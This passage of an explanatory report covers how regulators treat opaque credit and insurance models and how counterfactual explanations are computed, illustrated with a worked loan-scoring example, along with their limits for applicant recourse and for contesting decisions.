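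The IAIS also gives examples of explanations for customers, which vary in usefulness. In the underwriting example, the insurer uses SHAP values to tell the customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The customer learns which records to check, but not whether each factor raised or lowered the premium, or how much a correction would save. In the claims example, the insurer says it flagged a claim because the timing and nature of the incident "matched patterns requiring additional verification". Policyholders would struggle to dispute that without knowing what the patterns are. Insurers may have a reason to be vague, since the IAIS accepts that they may be unable to disclose details of how they detect fraud.

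In a third example, a chatbot answers a question about a policy, shows a confidence figure of 85%, and offers to connect the customer with a human agent. The figure does not explain the answer. The agent may be more useful, provided they can look up the policy.

### Counterfactuals for lay people

Singapore's technology and data protection agencies, IMDA and PDPC, noted in the 2020 edition of their model framework for AI governance that technical explainability may not be sufficient for the average consumer, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. A counterfactual could suit such a person better, such as telling a mortgage applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower.

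This modest recommendation concerns communication, and the counterfactual still has to be accurate for the individual. In the loan example, cutting the debt by 15% would raise the score only to 26. The applicant would need to cut it by 35% to reach 30.

### Conditions for using an opaque model in the UK

The ICO's *Task 3*, part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, gives more detailed conditions. The ICO prefers organisations to avoid opaque models where they can, especially when they process social or demographic data, because of the risk of bias and discrimination. It recommends the same approach to unconventional data about people, such as phone sensor readings or social media posts. It also says standards of justification in finance "largely dictate" transparent systems for credit and loan decisions. A lender that uses boosted trees already goes against this preference, because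 they are an ensemble method, which the ICO counts among the broadly "black box" techniques.

An organisation that still wants to use an opaque model should first consider the model's possible effects thoroughly and confirm that it can use the model responsibly. It should use the model only if supplementary tools can explain it well enough to suit the setting, reduce the risks and give the people affected meaningful information about the reasons for any given result. The organisation should also record how it chose the model.

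The ICO recommends combining tools in three layers:

- plots that show how the model behaves;
- measures of how much each input matters and how inputs interact;
- counterfactuals that show what would have to change for a different decision.

The counterfactuals are useful only if the model's inputs include things people can change. The organisation also needs to understand how the inputs interact before it can offer realistic alternatives. In the loan example, a lender that did not know about the deduction might advise a recently hired applicant to earn more, and the extra income could lower the score.

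The ICO warns that supplementary tools are often "imperfect approximations" or simpler surrogate models, and that relying on them too heavily may be misleading. It advises organisations to choose tools with high fidelity and to tell their staff and the people affected that the tools do not give a full picture of the model. An organisation following this advice would state in a refusal letter that its explanation is approximate. That would be more candid than the IAIS's sample message, which gives percentages with no such warning, although the IAIS notes the limitations elsewhere.

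The ICO and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues differ most over what should happen when the tools fall short. Under the ICO's conditions, an organisation should not use the model, however well it predicts. Under the proposed waiver, much better performance and extra safeguards could make up for a limited gap in explainability. The ICO's position better protects someone who wants to challenge a refusal, because monitoring and circuit breakers don't give that person reasons for it. The waiver is easier to justify where nobody outside the firm needs an explanation of each output, as when a bank uses a model to forecast losses across its whole loan book.

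Some firms avoid the dilemma by not using the opaque model to make decisions. The ICO found that banks and insurers increasingly train opaque "challenger" models on the same data as their interpretable, customer-facing models. They use the challengers to test performance and to find useful combinations of inputs. If a challenger's results influence decisions, for example because staff see them while deciding a case, the ICO expects the firm to explain the challenger to the same standard as the main model.

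### The latest guidance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, but institutions may adapt them to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a model's life cycle from 7 October 2028, according to the Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence risk management*. Institutions already have a practical handbook, which a group including 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped to write. It is the main part of a toolkit that MAS published in March 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains.

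OSFI published the final text of Canada's guideline E-23, on model risk, in September 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 May 2027. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worked from the 2023 draft, in which OSFI explicitly expected validators to ensure that the people concerned could understand the model. This is a demanding test for an opaque model, though how demanding depends on what counts as understanding and whose understanding the bank checks.

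The European insurance authority, EIOPA, issued a non-binding opinion on AI governance to national supervisors in August 2025. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the consultation draft as an example of regulators asking for more explainability where an AI system poses greater risks.

On 19 October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with the industry and its programmes for testing AI (*AI in financial services*, 2026). According to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules and focus on three areas: the treatment of customers, particularly vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. Explainability is not one of the three, so lenders may not find a clear statement of when a surrogate or counterfactual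 is good enough.

UK banks also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises their financial soundness. Its model risk principles (SS1/23) have applied since May 2024, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes them as a "live supervisory expectation with enforcement bite". The PRA counts a lack of explainability as one of the things that make a model complex, which can lead to stricter controls, but it does not ban models for being opaque.

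### Models that a firm does not fully understand

The regulators differ most sharply over third-party models. The UAE's central bank takes the strictest position that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found. Under its 2022 standards, a firm that does not fully understand such a model must not consider it fit for purpose, so human oversight or good charts would not be enough.

Other authorities allow banks to use a supplier's model even when the supplier keeps most of its workings secret. US guidance from 2011 recognised that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which measures how outputs respond to changed inputs, and on comparisons with other models. Japan's Financial Services Agency concedes that a bank may have to validate a supplier's model with the best information available.

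Singapore's new guidelines hold institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Accountability gives an institution a reason to learn how a supplier's model works, but it is a weaker condition than the UAE's because an institution can accept responsibility for a model it only partly understands. The FCA has a related concern and warns of "overreliance" on AI providers in its October examples, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

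The UAE's rule is clear and gives firms a strong reason to demand information from suppliers. It could also rule out many models, including the third-party models that half the firms in the 2024 UK survey only partly understood. How many it rules out depends largely on how "fully" is interpreted. A strict reading would exclude every large neural network that a firm buys. The rule would be closer to what other supervisors expect if a firm needed to know only the model's design, data and limits.

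The table below starts with the mandatory standard and continues through supervisory expectations and non-binding guidance to the staff paper.

| Source | Substitute for a full explanation | Main condition | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE central bank, 2022 standards | None for bought-in models | The firm must fully understand the model | Standards with mandatory wording |
| UK PRA, SS1/23 | None specified | Low explainability adds to a model's complexity and can lead to stricter controls | Supervisory expectation, in force since May 2024 |
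| MAS, 2026 guidelines | Oversight and risk controls | Measures must match the risk, and institutions remain accountable for third-party AI | Supervisory expectation, final, applies in stages from October 2027 |
| OSFI, guideline E-23 | None specified in the 2023 draft | Under the draft, validators ensure that the people concerned can understand the model | Supervisory guideline, final, applies from May 2027 |
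| ICO | A combination of explanation tools, including surrogates and counterfactuals | The tools must explain the model well enough for its use, and the organisation must disclose their limits | Guidance on complying with data protection law |
| FCA, 2026 examples | None specified | Firms apply existing rules to AI | Examples of practice, no new rules |
| EIOPA, 2025 opinion | None specified in the passages cited here | Higher-risk uses call for more explainability | Non-binding opinion for national supervisors |
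| IAIS | Guardrails or human oversight | The desired explainability is out of reach; a simpler model is an alternative where risks are high | Advice to supervisors, no new requirements |
| IMDA and PDPC, 2020 framework | Counterfactuals | The audience is lay people whom a technical explanation would not help | Voluntary framework |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Several explanation methods, or a waiver with safeguards | For a waiver, clearly better performance and a limited explainability gap | Staff paper, authors' views only |

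## How a counterfactual explanation is found

Some regulators recommend counterfactual explanations, and the Court of Justice mentioned them in C-203/22. A program searches for one by repeatedly changing the applicant's inputs and running the model on each changed version. It stops when it finds a version that the model approves and that differs little from the real applicant, and then reports the difference.

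Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the method its usual form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. The definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so it suits a model whose inner workings nobody can read. It does not specify what counts as small, and Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that even the assumption that a sensible measure of similarity exists is contentious.

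### A search by hand

The lender's staff could run a crude search by changing one input at a time for the refused applicant, who has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and six months in the job. The applicant would be approved if the debt fell to 6.5 or the time in the job rose to 20 months. If only income changes, the hidden deduction keeps the score below 30 until income reaches 62.

Staff who tried incomes of 41, 42 and 43 and then extrapolated would tell the applicant that 47 was enough. But the model gives an income of 47 a score of 15. Staff therefore need to run any answer found by a shortcut through the model before sending it out.

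Changing two inputs at once gives more answers. An income of 45 with ten months in the job scores exactly 30, because 45 is just low enough to avoid the deduction. Many other combinations also work, and each gives a true statement about the model, so the program needs a rule for choosing among them.

### The objective and the distance

Write x for the real applicant, x′ for the altered one, f for the model and y′ for the desired output, here 30. Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that minimises

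λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the output is far from the target. The second, d, is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. This search is similar to training a neural network, except that it adjusts the example and keeps the parameters fixed, so ordinary training algorithms can run this search.

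Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating d by dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's spread and adding up the results. Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of people's distances from the median. For incomes of 25, 30, 40, 50 and 90, the median is 40, the distances from it are 15, 10, 0, 10 and 50, and the spread is 10. It would still be 10 if the highest earner made 900. But if more than half of the lender's applicants had reached the 24-month cap on time in the job, the spread of that feature would be zero and the program could not divide by it.

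Suppose the spreads are 10 for income, 2 for debt and 10 for months. The table compares four changes that bring the score to exactly 30.

| Change | Total in thousands of euros and months | Total in euros and months | Cost after dividing by the spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt from 10 to 6.5 | 3.5 | 3,500 | 1.75 |
| Time in job from 6 to 20 months | 14 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Income from 40 to 62 | 22 | 22,000 | 2.2 |
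| Income to 45 and time in job to 10 months | 9 | 5,004 | 0.9 |

The debt change is the smallest when amounts are entered in thousands of euros, but waiting 14 months is the smallest when they are entered in euros. Dividing by the spreads removes this dependence on units, and the mixed change is then the smallest. No other change to these three inputs is smaller than 0.9 on this scale.

With these spreads, the best compromise at λ = 0.01 is an income of 42, which scores only 25. At λ = 0.1 it is an income of 45 with eight months in the job, which scores 29, and at λ = 1 it is the same income with 9.8 months, which scores 29.9. As λ increases, the time in the job approaches ten months from below, so the lender has to aim slightly above the threshold to avoid describing another refusal.

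The search can also stop before it finds the best result. If it starts from a high income, it may stop at 62, because every small step from there either moves further from the applicant's actual data or results in a refusal. Wachter and colleagues run the search several times from random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### How the distance picks the reason

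Wachter and colleagues tested different distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-test score. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the answer was a test score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale. With the spread-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9. Grades span a much narrower range than test scores, so even an absurd jump in grades was small when measured by plain squared distance.

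Squared distances also tend to spread a change across all the inputs. In the loan example, the plain squared distance (in thousands of euros and months) would give an income of 41.3, a debt of 7.3 and 6.7 months in the job, which is a valid counterfactual but awkward to explain in a letter to the applicant.

The spreads are calculated from a particular set of people, and a different set can produce a different explanation. If debts in the lender's data had a spread of 7 instead of 2, cutting the debt to 6.5 would be a distance of only 0.5, which is smaller than the distance for the mixed change, even though the applicant and the model would be the same. The reason the applicant hears therefore depends on the distance measure, which the lender chooses.

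Researchers haven't settled on how to measure the closeness of a counterfactual to the original case. *FlowCF* (2026), which generates counterfactuals for data that mix numbers and categories, scales numbers by their standard deviation, while *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses Gower distance, which was designed for such mixed data. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) measures changes in percentiles, so moving somebody from the 50th to the 70th percentile of income counts as 0.2. One of its formulas also counts a step as larger for people who already rank high, on the view that going from the 90th to the 95th percentile is harder than going from the 50th to the 55th. This comes closer to measuring effort, though it still assumes by default that a percentile of debt is as hard to shift as a percentile of income.

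Some evidence suggests that none of the standard measures captures what people want from an explanation. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. They compared the ratings with seven common measures, including distance and the number of changed features. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining measures did not reliably help. The participants were judging cases that were not their own. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could dependably detect only strong correlations, but a measure that was a good substitute for human judgement should have produced one.

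### Added constraints

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods, notes that explanations chosen only for being close to the original input and producing the right output are often unrealistic or impractical. Later methods therefore add conditions, which trade off against one another.

One aim is to change few features. Measuring distance by the sum of absolute changes encourages this but does not ensure it, and the winner in the table still changes two. DiCE, the program presented in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019), finds a counterfactual and then restores the original values of numerical features that changed only a little, for as long as the new decision holds. Another program, CFNOW, moves back towards the original input as part of the search itself. According to *Trustworthy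 AI in Digital Health* (2026), it first finds any altered input that gets the other decision and then refines it to improve its quality.

The explanation that such a search finds can depend on where it starts. Suppose the lender starts with a successful applicant who has an income of 40, a debt of 3 and 12 months in the job. It can put the months back to six and let the debt rise to 6.5, so the explanation given to the refused applicant is about debt. If it starts with a successful applicant who has an income of 44, a debt of 9 and 24 months in the job, it can restore the refused applicant's income and debt and then cut the months to 20, so the explanation is about time in the job.

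The altered person should also be somebody who could exist. In one of Mothilal and colleagues' results, the model placed a single woman of 22 with a high school education in the lower income group. The counterfactual that moved her to the higher group was a married man of 65 with a master's degree. Limiting each value to the range seen in the data, as Wachter and colleagues do in a diabetes example, would not have prevented this, because each value is ordinary by itself. Furman and colleagues instead train a second model on the data to estimate how likely the whole combination is. *Fair Recourse for All* trains a network to reconstruct typical cases and treats cases that the network reconstructs badly as unrealistic. Mothilal and colleagues also filter out counterfactuals that break known causal rules, such as those that give a person a higher degree at a younger age.

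A realistic change may still be out of reach for the person concerned. DiCE lets users set limits (such as no income above 200,000) or name the features that may change. Ustun and colleagues build such limits into the search. For example, age stays fixed, education can only go up, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. A solver then returns the easiest permitted change or proves that there is none. This proof is useful because an ordinary search can miss a permitted change that exists.

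Ustun and colleagues used data on 30,000 credit card customers to compare versions of a model that differed little in accuracy. Some versions left every refused person a permitted way to get approved, but others left some people with none. The obstacle was an input recording whether someone had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. The researchers suggest recording recent defaults instead.

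The last common condition is to offer several different answers, since one of them may suit the applicant better. DiCE searches for all the answers together and adds a reward for diversity to the objective. For two answers, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², where the distance is the average scaled difference between them. With the spreads above, the reward is 0.76 if one answer changes the debt to 6.5 and the other changes the job tenure to 20 months, but only 0.03 if the two answers are debts of 6.5 and 6.4. In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's answers changed the neural network's decision even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten, whereas simpler methods increasingly produced duplicates or failures. However, DiCE's answers lay further from the original person.

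These conditions don't cover what applicants infer from the answer. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that an applicant will assume that exceeding the target is safe. The answer in the table that requires the smallest change is an income of 45 with ten months in the job, but an income of 46 with the same ten months scores 16.

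### What the program needs to see

Although the definition mentions only inputs and outputs, many methods need more than these. Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE both follow gradients. They calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input, then change the inputs in the most promising direction. They assume a model whose output varies smoothly with its inputs, such as a neural network, and normally use the model's parameters to compute the gradients. A lender can do this with its own network, but an outsider who can only submit applications cannot.

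Boosted trees have no useful slopes because their output stays flat until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps. A tiny change in income, for example, usually changes nothing. The original method therefore does not run directly on boosted trees, which the banks in the ECB's workshops mainly used for credit scoring. Descriptions of the software can obscure this. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) calls DiCE "model-agnostic" but also says that it typically uses gradients.

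The solver by Ustun and colleagues needs the coefficients of a linear model, and population data to calculate its percentile costs. They suggest handling other models with a linear approximation around the applicant, but acknowledge that the solver could then no longer prove that no change exists. In the loan example, using the approximation would repeat the staff's mistake and lead to a recommended income of 47.

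Other methods need only the model's outputs and some example cases, but they can fail to find a counterfactual. Liedeker and colleagues applied one to XGBoost models, searching near typical members of the desired class. It failed more than half the time, finding a valid counterfactual for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms, 211 of 423 people in the obesity data and 25 of 60 in the heart data. This was one method tested on three small problems, and others may do better. Furman and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether they would for lenders, because its classifiers are logistic regressions and neural networks.

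Huang and Grote propose letting the people affected do some of the searching. A person could test a limited number of changes of their own choosing on the model, mainly to help them contest a decision. The refused applicant could test the effect of repaying the amount of debt they can afford to, and the lender's choice of distance would no longer matter. Lenders may object that these answers help outsiders reconstruct the model, a concern Ustun and colleagues raise about lists of counterfactuals.

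### Five types of counterfactual

All these methods look for an altered case with a different result. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) asked what else a counterfactual could be. They listed nine properties a method might have, such as always returning an answer or guaranteeing that the decision changes, and worked out which can occur together. This gave them five types of counterfactual. A "necessary" reason is a set of values the person has whose absence would change the decision, while a "sufficient" reason is a set of values whose presence would change it.

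| Type | What it claims | For the refused applicant | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Nobody without these values gets this decision | None | No |
| Local necessary | This person would get another decision if these values changed to anything else and the rest stayed the same | None | No |
| Global sufficient | Anybody with these values gets another decision | Income 65 and debt 10 | Yes |
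| Local sufficient, "sceptical" | The same guarantee, using only values that this person lacks | Income 63 and debt 9 | No |
| Local sufficient, "credulous" | This person would get another decision with these new values if the rest stayed the same | Debt 6.5 | Yes |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that every method that picks the closest altered case returns the credulous type, whatever distance measure it uses. Nearly all existing methods work this way. The credulous type is the least demanding, because it compares only two cases. A debt of 6.5 would have been enough for this applicant, but somebody else with that debt, six months in the job and an income of 30 scores 20. The sceptical answer in the table holds for everybody with that income and debt, however long they have been in their job. Amgoud and Cooper show that no method can always provide such an answer. If a method uses only new values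 and guarantees the result for everyone who has them, it must sometimes return nothing.

They think necessary reasons would suit people best because they are short and cover many changes at once. They base this on general research about which explanations people prefer, and did not test the five types on anyone. Refused borrowers would seldom get a necessary reason, because when a score has a cut-off, almost any value can change for the worse without changing the refusal. For example, a debt of 11 leads to a refusal just as a debt of 10 does.

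Amgoud and Cooper also studied how much computation each type takes when the inputs are yes-or-no values and the model is a known logical formula. Checking that a credulous answer works is quick, but checking that it is the closest one is coNP-complete, the same complexity class that Bassan and colleagues found for sufficient reasons in tree ensembles. So a lender can confirm with a single query that the applicant would have got the loan with a debt of 6.5, but with a large model it may be unable to confirm that no smaller change would have been enough.

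## What a counterfactual explanation can prove

A correct counterfactual shows what the model would decide about one altered applicant. If the lender writes that a debt of 6,500 euros would have secured the loan, the refused applicant learns that the model approves somebody with an income of 40,000 euros, a debt of 6,500 euros and six months in the job. The applicant can also infer that the model uses debt, since nothing else changed. A counterfactual that changes several inputs shows only that at least one of them matters.

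The letter would also be true if the lender used the formula I − 2D + 0.5M with no deduction. That formula also gives the applicant 23 points, and 30 at a debt of 6.5. If the same person earned 46 and owed 6.5, however, the simpler formula would give 36 points and the real one 21. An accurate counterfactual can therefore fit models that work quite differently, and the applicant cannot tell from it which one made the decision.

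Counterfactuals still have advantages, which Huang and Grote set out before criticising the approach. A program can generate one with little effort, the lender does not have to disclose the model, and a layperson can understand the result. At some point between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about how the past might have gone differently, whereas people need some training to read summary statistics about a model. Because counterfactuals take little effort to produce, they also help to answer critics who think a right to explanation puts a heavier burden on organisations that use models than other institutions bear.

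Most people who receive a counterfactual want advice on how to get a different decision next time, or grounds for saying that this decision was wrong, but the counterfactual gives them only one fact about the model.

### Why accurate advice can fail

Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome "from a fixed model". In practice, both the model and the person's circumstances may change before the person reapplies. Suppose the refused applicant pays the debt down to 6.5 and gets a pay rise from 40 to 46 in the same month. The score is 46 − 13 + 3 − 15 = 21, two points lower than before. The applicant has followed the advice and earns more, yet the lender refuses again. The letter was accurate because it described a case in which only the debt changed.

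Günther and colleagues use "monotonicity" for the assumption that exceeding the target is safe, and extend it to improvements in other inputs. In the loan model, the assumption holds for debt and time in the job, but not for income.

Applicants also assume that the counterfactual is stable, meaning that the advice still holds if their other circumstances change moderately. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance by 10,000 dollars. She plans to save 5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she reapplies. If the model treats a 34-year-old differently, her savings may not help. She might also assume that the advice is stable around the input, meaning that the same change would work for people similar to her.

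Counterfactual searches usually look for the smallest change, which makes instability more likely because they tend to stop right at the threshold. With a debt of 6.5, a one-euro drop in income would lead to another refusal. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither form of stability is uninformative, in the formal sense that it gives no robust description of how the model behaves.

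People also cannot change inputs one at a time, as the search program does. The applicant would get the loan at an income of 62 if nothing else changed. But few people get a 55% rise from their current employer, and an applicant who changed jobs to earn 62 would start again at zero months in the job. The score would then be 62 − 20 + 0 − 15 = 27. A counterfactual describes a different state of affairs, but not the action that would bring it about or that action's side effects.

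### When the lender changes the model

Lenders retrain their models as new data come in, and the new model may reject an applicant who followed advice based on the old one. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) adds that competition for limited places can also make good advice fail. If every rejected candidate improves, the cut-off rises, and some are rejected again despite following the advice.

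*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that advice can also undermine itself. In its running example, a company uses a model to choose candidates for software engineering interviews. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The degree is a cause of being qualified, because studying for it makes people better engineers. GitHub activity is an effect, because skilled programmers tend to be active there.

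A candidate can inflate the activity figure with a tool that posts trivial changes every day, without becoming more qualified. If many candidates do this, activity stops predicting skill and the next version of the model gives it no weight, so the candidates who followed the advice then gain nothing.

Something similar could happen with debt. An applicant who repays 3,500 euros can better afford a new loan, but one who moves the debt to a relative has changed little besides the lender's record. If enough applicants moved their debts this way, a low recorded debt would become a weaker sign that somebody will repay, and a retrained model might give it less weight.

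König and colleagues simulated this process, comparing ordinary counterfactuals with a method that recommends only changes likely to make the person better qualified. In a setting based on real college admissions data, retraining cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals by nearly 80%, but did not change the rate for those who had followed the improvement method. The researchers had made effects easier to change than causes, so the ordinary method recommended changing effects. The experiment shows that such advice can fail badly, but not how often it does in practice. The improvement method also requires knowledge of what causes what, which lenders seldom have in full.

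Even advice to change a cause can go wrong. In one constructed example, 55% of candidates with a degree are qualified, so the model accepts them all. The rejected candidates have no degree and tend to be low in autonomy, a trait that matters for the job but is not an input to the model. If they earn degrees, only about 18% will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who already had one.

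### Explanation cards

To deal with instability, Günther and colleagues propose that lenders send each counterfactual with an explanation card, a short text stating which conclusions the reader can and cannot draw. On their sample card, for a model trained on old German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. According to the card, this will work as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The warning about the checking account is valuable because few applicants would guess that opening one could lead to a refusal.

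In the loan example, the lender could recommend reducing the debt to 6,000 euros instead of 6,500. The extra 500 euros of repayment would leave room for a small fall in income. On the card, the lender would state that this is enough if the applicant stays in the job and earns between 39,000 and 45,000 euros, and that anyone who gets a bigger rise should wait until they have been in the job for a year. The applicant would also learn from the card what the fifteen-point deduction means in practice, which the bare counterfactual did not show.

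Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either form of stability is informative in their sense. The stable range may be too small to be useful, but the card will show this, so the applicant will know not to rely on the advice. Much of the value comes from making the lender responsible for establishing that range, since the applicant cannot examine the model.

The sample card comes from a single decision tree, where the stable range is easy to read off. For a large ensemble, the lender would have to verify that the model approves every possible applicant within the range. This is closely related to checking a sufficient reason, which Bassan and colleagues showed to be intractable for ensembles in the worst case. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstanding. A card also describes only the current model, so its advice may no longer hold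 after retraining. A lender could promise to honour the card's advice for a year, but it might then have to lend to people whom its new model considers too risky.

### When the person has nothing to change

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) sorts the inputs of a mortgage model by whether the applicant can change them. Applicants can improve their credit score, make a larger down payment or ask for a smaller loan. They cannot change their gender, the number of units in the property, the purpose of the loan or the interest rate, which the lender sets. The method attaches a penalty of 100 million to any change in these inputs, so the search in effect never selects one.

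In some cases no permitted change is enough to alter the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives a small example with two inputs, whether the applicant is 60 or older and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. In the data, most younger people with that much in savings repaid, and most without it did not. Most older people did not repay, with or without the savings. The most accurate model therefore refuses everybody aged 60 or over, so a 62-year-old cannot get the loan however much they save.

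A lender might still send this person a list of reasons that includes low savings. Cheon and colleagues call such lists "reasons without recourse" and argue that they can hurt people by leading them to try changes that will not work. For one applicant refused by a boosted-tree model, each of the four inputs with the largest SHAP values either could not be changed by the applicant or would not have altered the result, though two other inputs would have worked.

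Their alternative is a responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to one input that lead to approval. In the loan example, the applicant could reduce the debt to any of ten whole numbers from 0 to 9, and seven of them are low enough, so debt scores 0.7. Time in the job can rise to any number of months from 7 to 24, but only the last five values lead to approval, so it scores 0.28. The score treats every permitted change as equally likely, although clearing a debt is much harder than reducing it by a tenth. It is mainly useful for finding inputs that score zero. If every input scores zero, the person either cannot get approval or must change several inputs together.

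According to *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), researchers often overlook refusals that nobody can reverse, because they test their methods with simple limits on what can change, such as a fixed age. These refusals appear only with more realistic limits. The paper proposes checking for them before deployment, while the lender can still choose a different model.

In other settings, recourse is the wrong aim. A patient a model diagnoses with heart disease wants a correct diagnosis, not a description of a healthier person. An insurer that suspects fraud because of a claim's timing could say that the model would have accepted the claim a month later. That would teach a dishonest claimant how to avoid detection, and it would not help an honest one, who cannot change when the accident happened. A student wrongly accused of cheating has nothing to improve. These people need a way to show that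 the model is wrong about them.

### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make an organisation reverse its decision. They call a decision normatively incorrect if it is wrong by the organisation's own standards. A bank, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, so refusing somebody who would have repaid is normatively incorrect.

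The bank cannot observe future repayment, so it sets a cut-off for the probability of repayment and accepts that it will sometimes be wrong. A refusal is epistemically correct, or correct given the information used, if the true probability of repayment for people with the applicant's true inputs is at or below the cut-off. The actual decision can differ from the epistemically correct one because the model estimates the probability badly or the bank has recorded the wrong inputs. The table starts with the strongest grounds for reversing a decision.

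| Level | What the person can show | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the fact that matters, such as whether the applicant will repay | Relevant facts that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The person's true inputs do not justify the decision | Incorrect input values, or disagreement among equally good models |
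| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about this person or somebody similar | A counterfactual that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability estimate is wrong for this person or somebody similar | A local surrogate that conflicts with a sound intuition |

A counterfactual reaches only the third level. Suppose a lender using the loan model refuses an applicant who scores 18, with an income of 46, a debt of 8 and six months in their job. The counterfactual is that with an income of 45, the applicant would have scored 32 and been approved. The applicant objects that two people so alike should get the same decision.

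If that intuition is right, the lender has made a mistake, because it would treat the two differently. But the mistake could be the approval at 45. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when the intuition holds and the counterfactual is close enough, the model must be wrong about at least one of the two cases.

Their counterexample shows why the theorem proves no more than this. The model's only input is a person's true chance of repaying, from 0 to 1. The lender should approve people at 0.5 or above, but the model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. It therefore refuses somebody at 0.2 and approves somebody at 0.26, although both should get the same answer. Both should be refused, so the decision on the person at 0.2 was correct.

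The intuition can also be wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the older one can legally sign the contract. In the loan example, people who have recently started well-paid jobs might default more often.

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German credit data that refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. The researchers found this case by searching all the refused applicants for the closest counterfactual. They had also let the tree grow without limit, which left it less accurate than a much smaller tree (68% against 73%). The example is good evidence that the model is faulty, but it does not establish that this applicant deserved the loan.

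Huang and Grote set a lower bar, asking whether the information shows a possibility of error serious enough to make the organisation review the case. By that standard, the applicant who asked for 1,344 marks has a strong argument. Freiesleben and colleagues would reply that most models make errors somewhere, so a nearby error is weak evidence. Both positions are reasonable, since the first concerns whether to open a review and the second concerns its outcome. A refused applicant should therefore use a strange counterfactual to ask for a review, but look for other evidence to win it.

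### Wrong data and missing facts

A counterfactual explanation provides the most straightforward evidence when an input is incorrect. If the lender's file shows a debt of 10 but the applicant owes 6, the explanation can show that the model would have approved the loan with the correct figure. This argument assumes that the model is right, which a lender that relies on the model can hardly dispute.

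A counterfactual reveals such an error only by luck. The applicant will notice that something is wrong if the letter says a debt of 6.5 would have been low enough, but will probably suspect nothing if it says 20 months in the job would have been enough. Huang and Grote therefore think a lender should show people the data on file and ask them to confirm it.

Freiesleben and colleagues would add what-if access, which lets the person choose a limited number of alternative inputs and see what the model returns. Under their definition, the model returns its probability estimate, which is more useful than a plain yes or no. The model refuses the applicant at incomes of both 45 and 46, and only the scores would show the drop between them.

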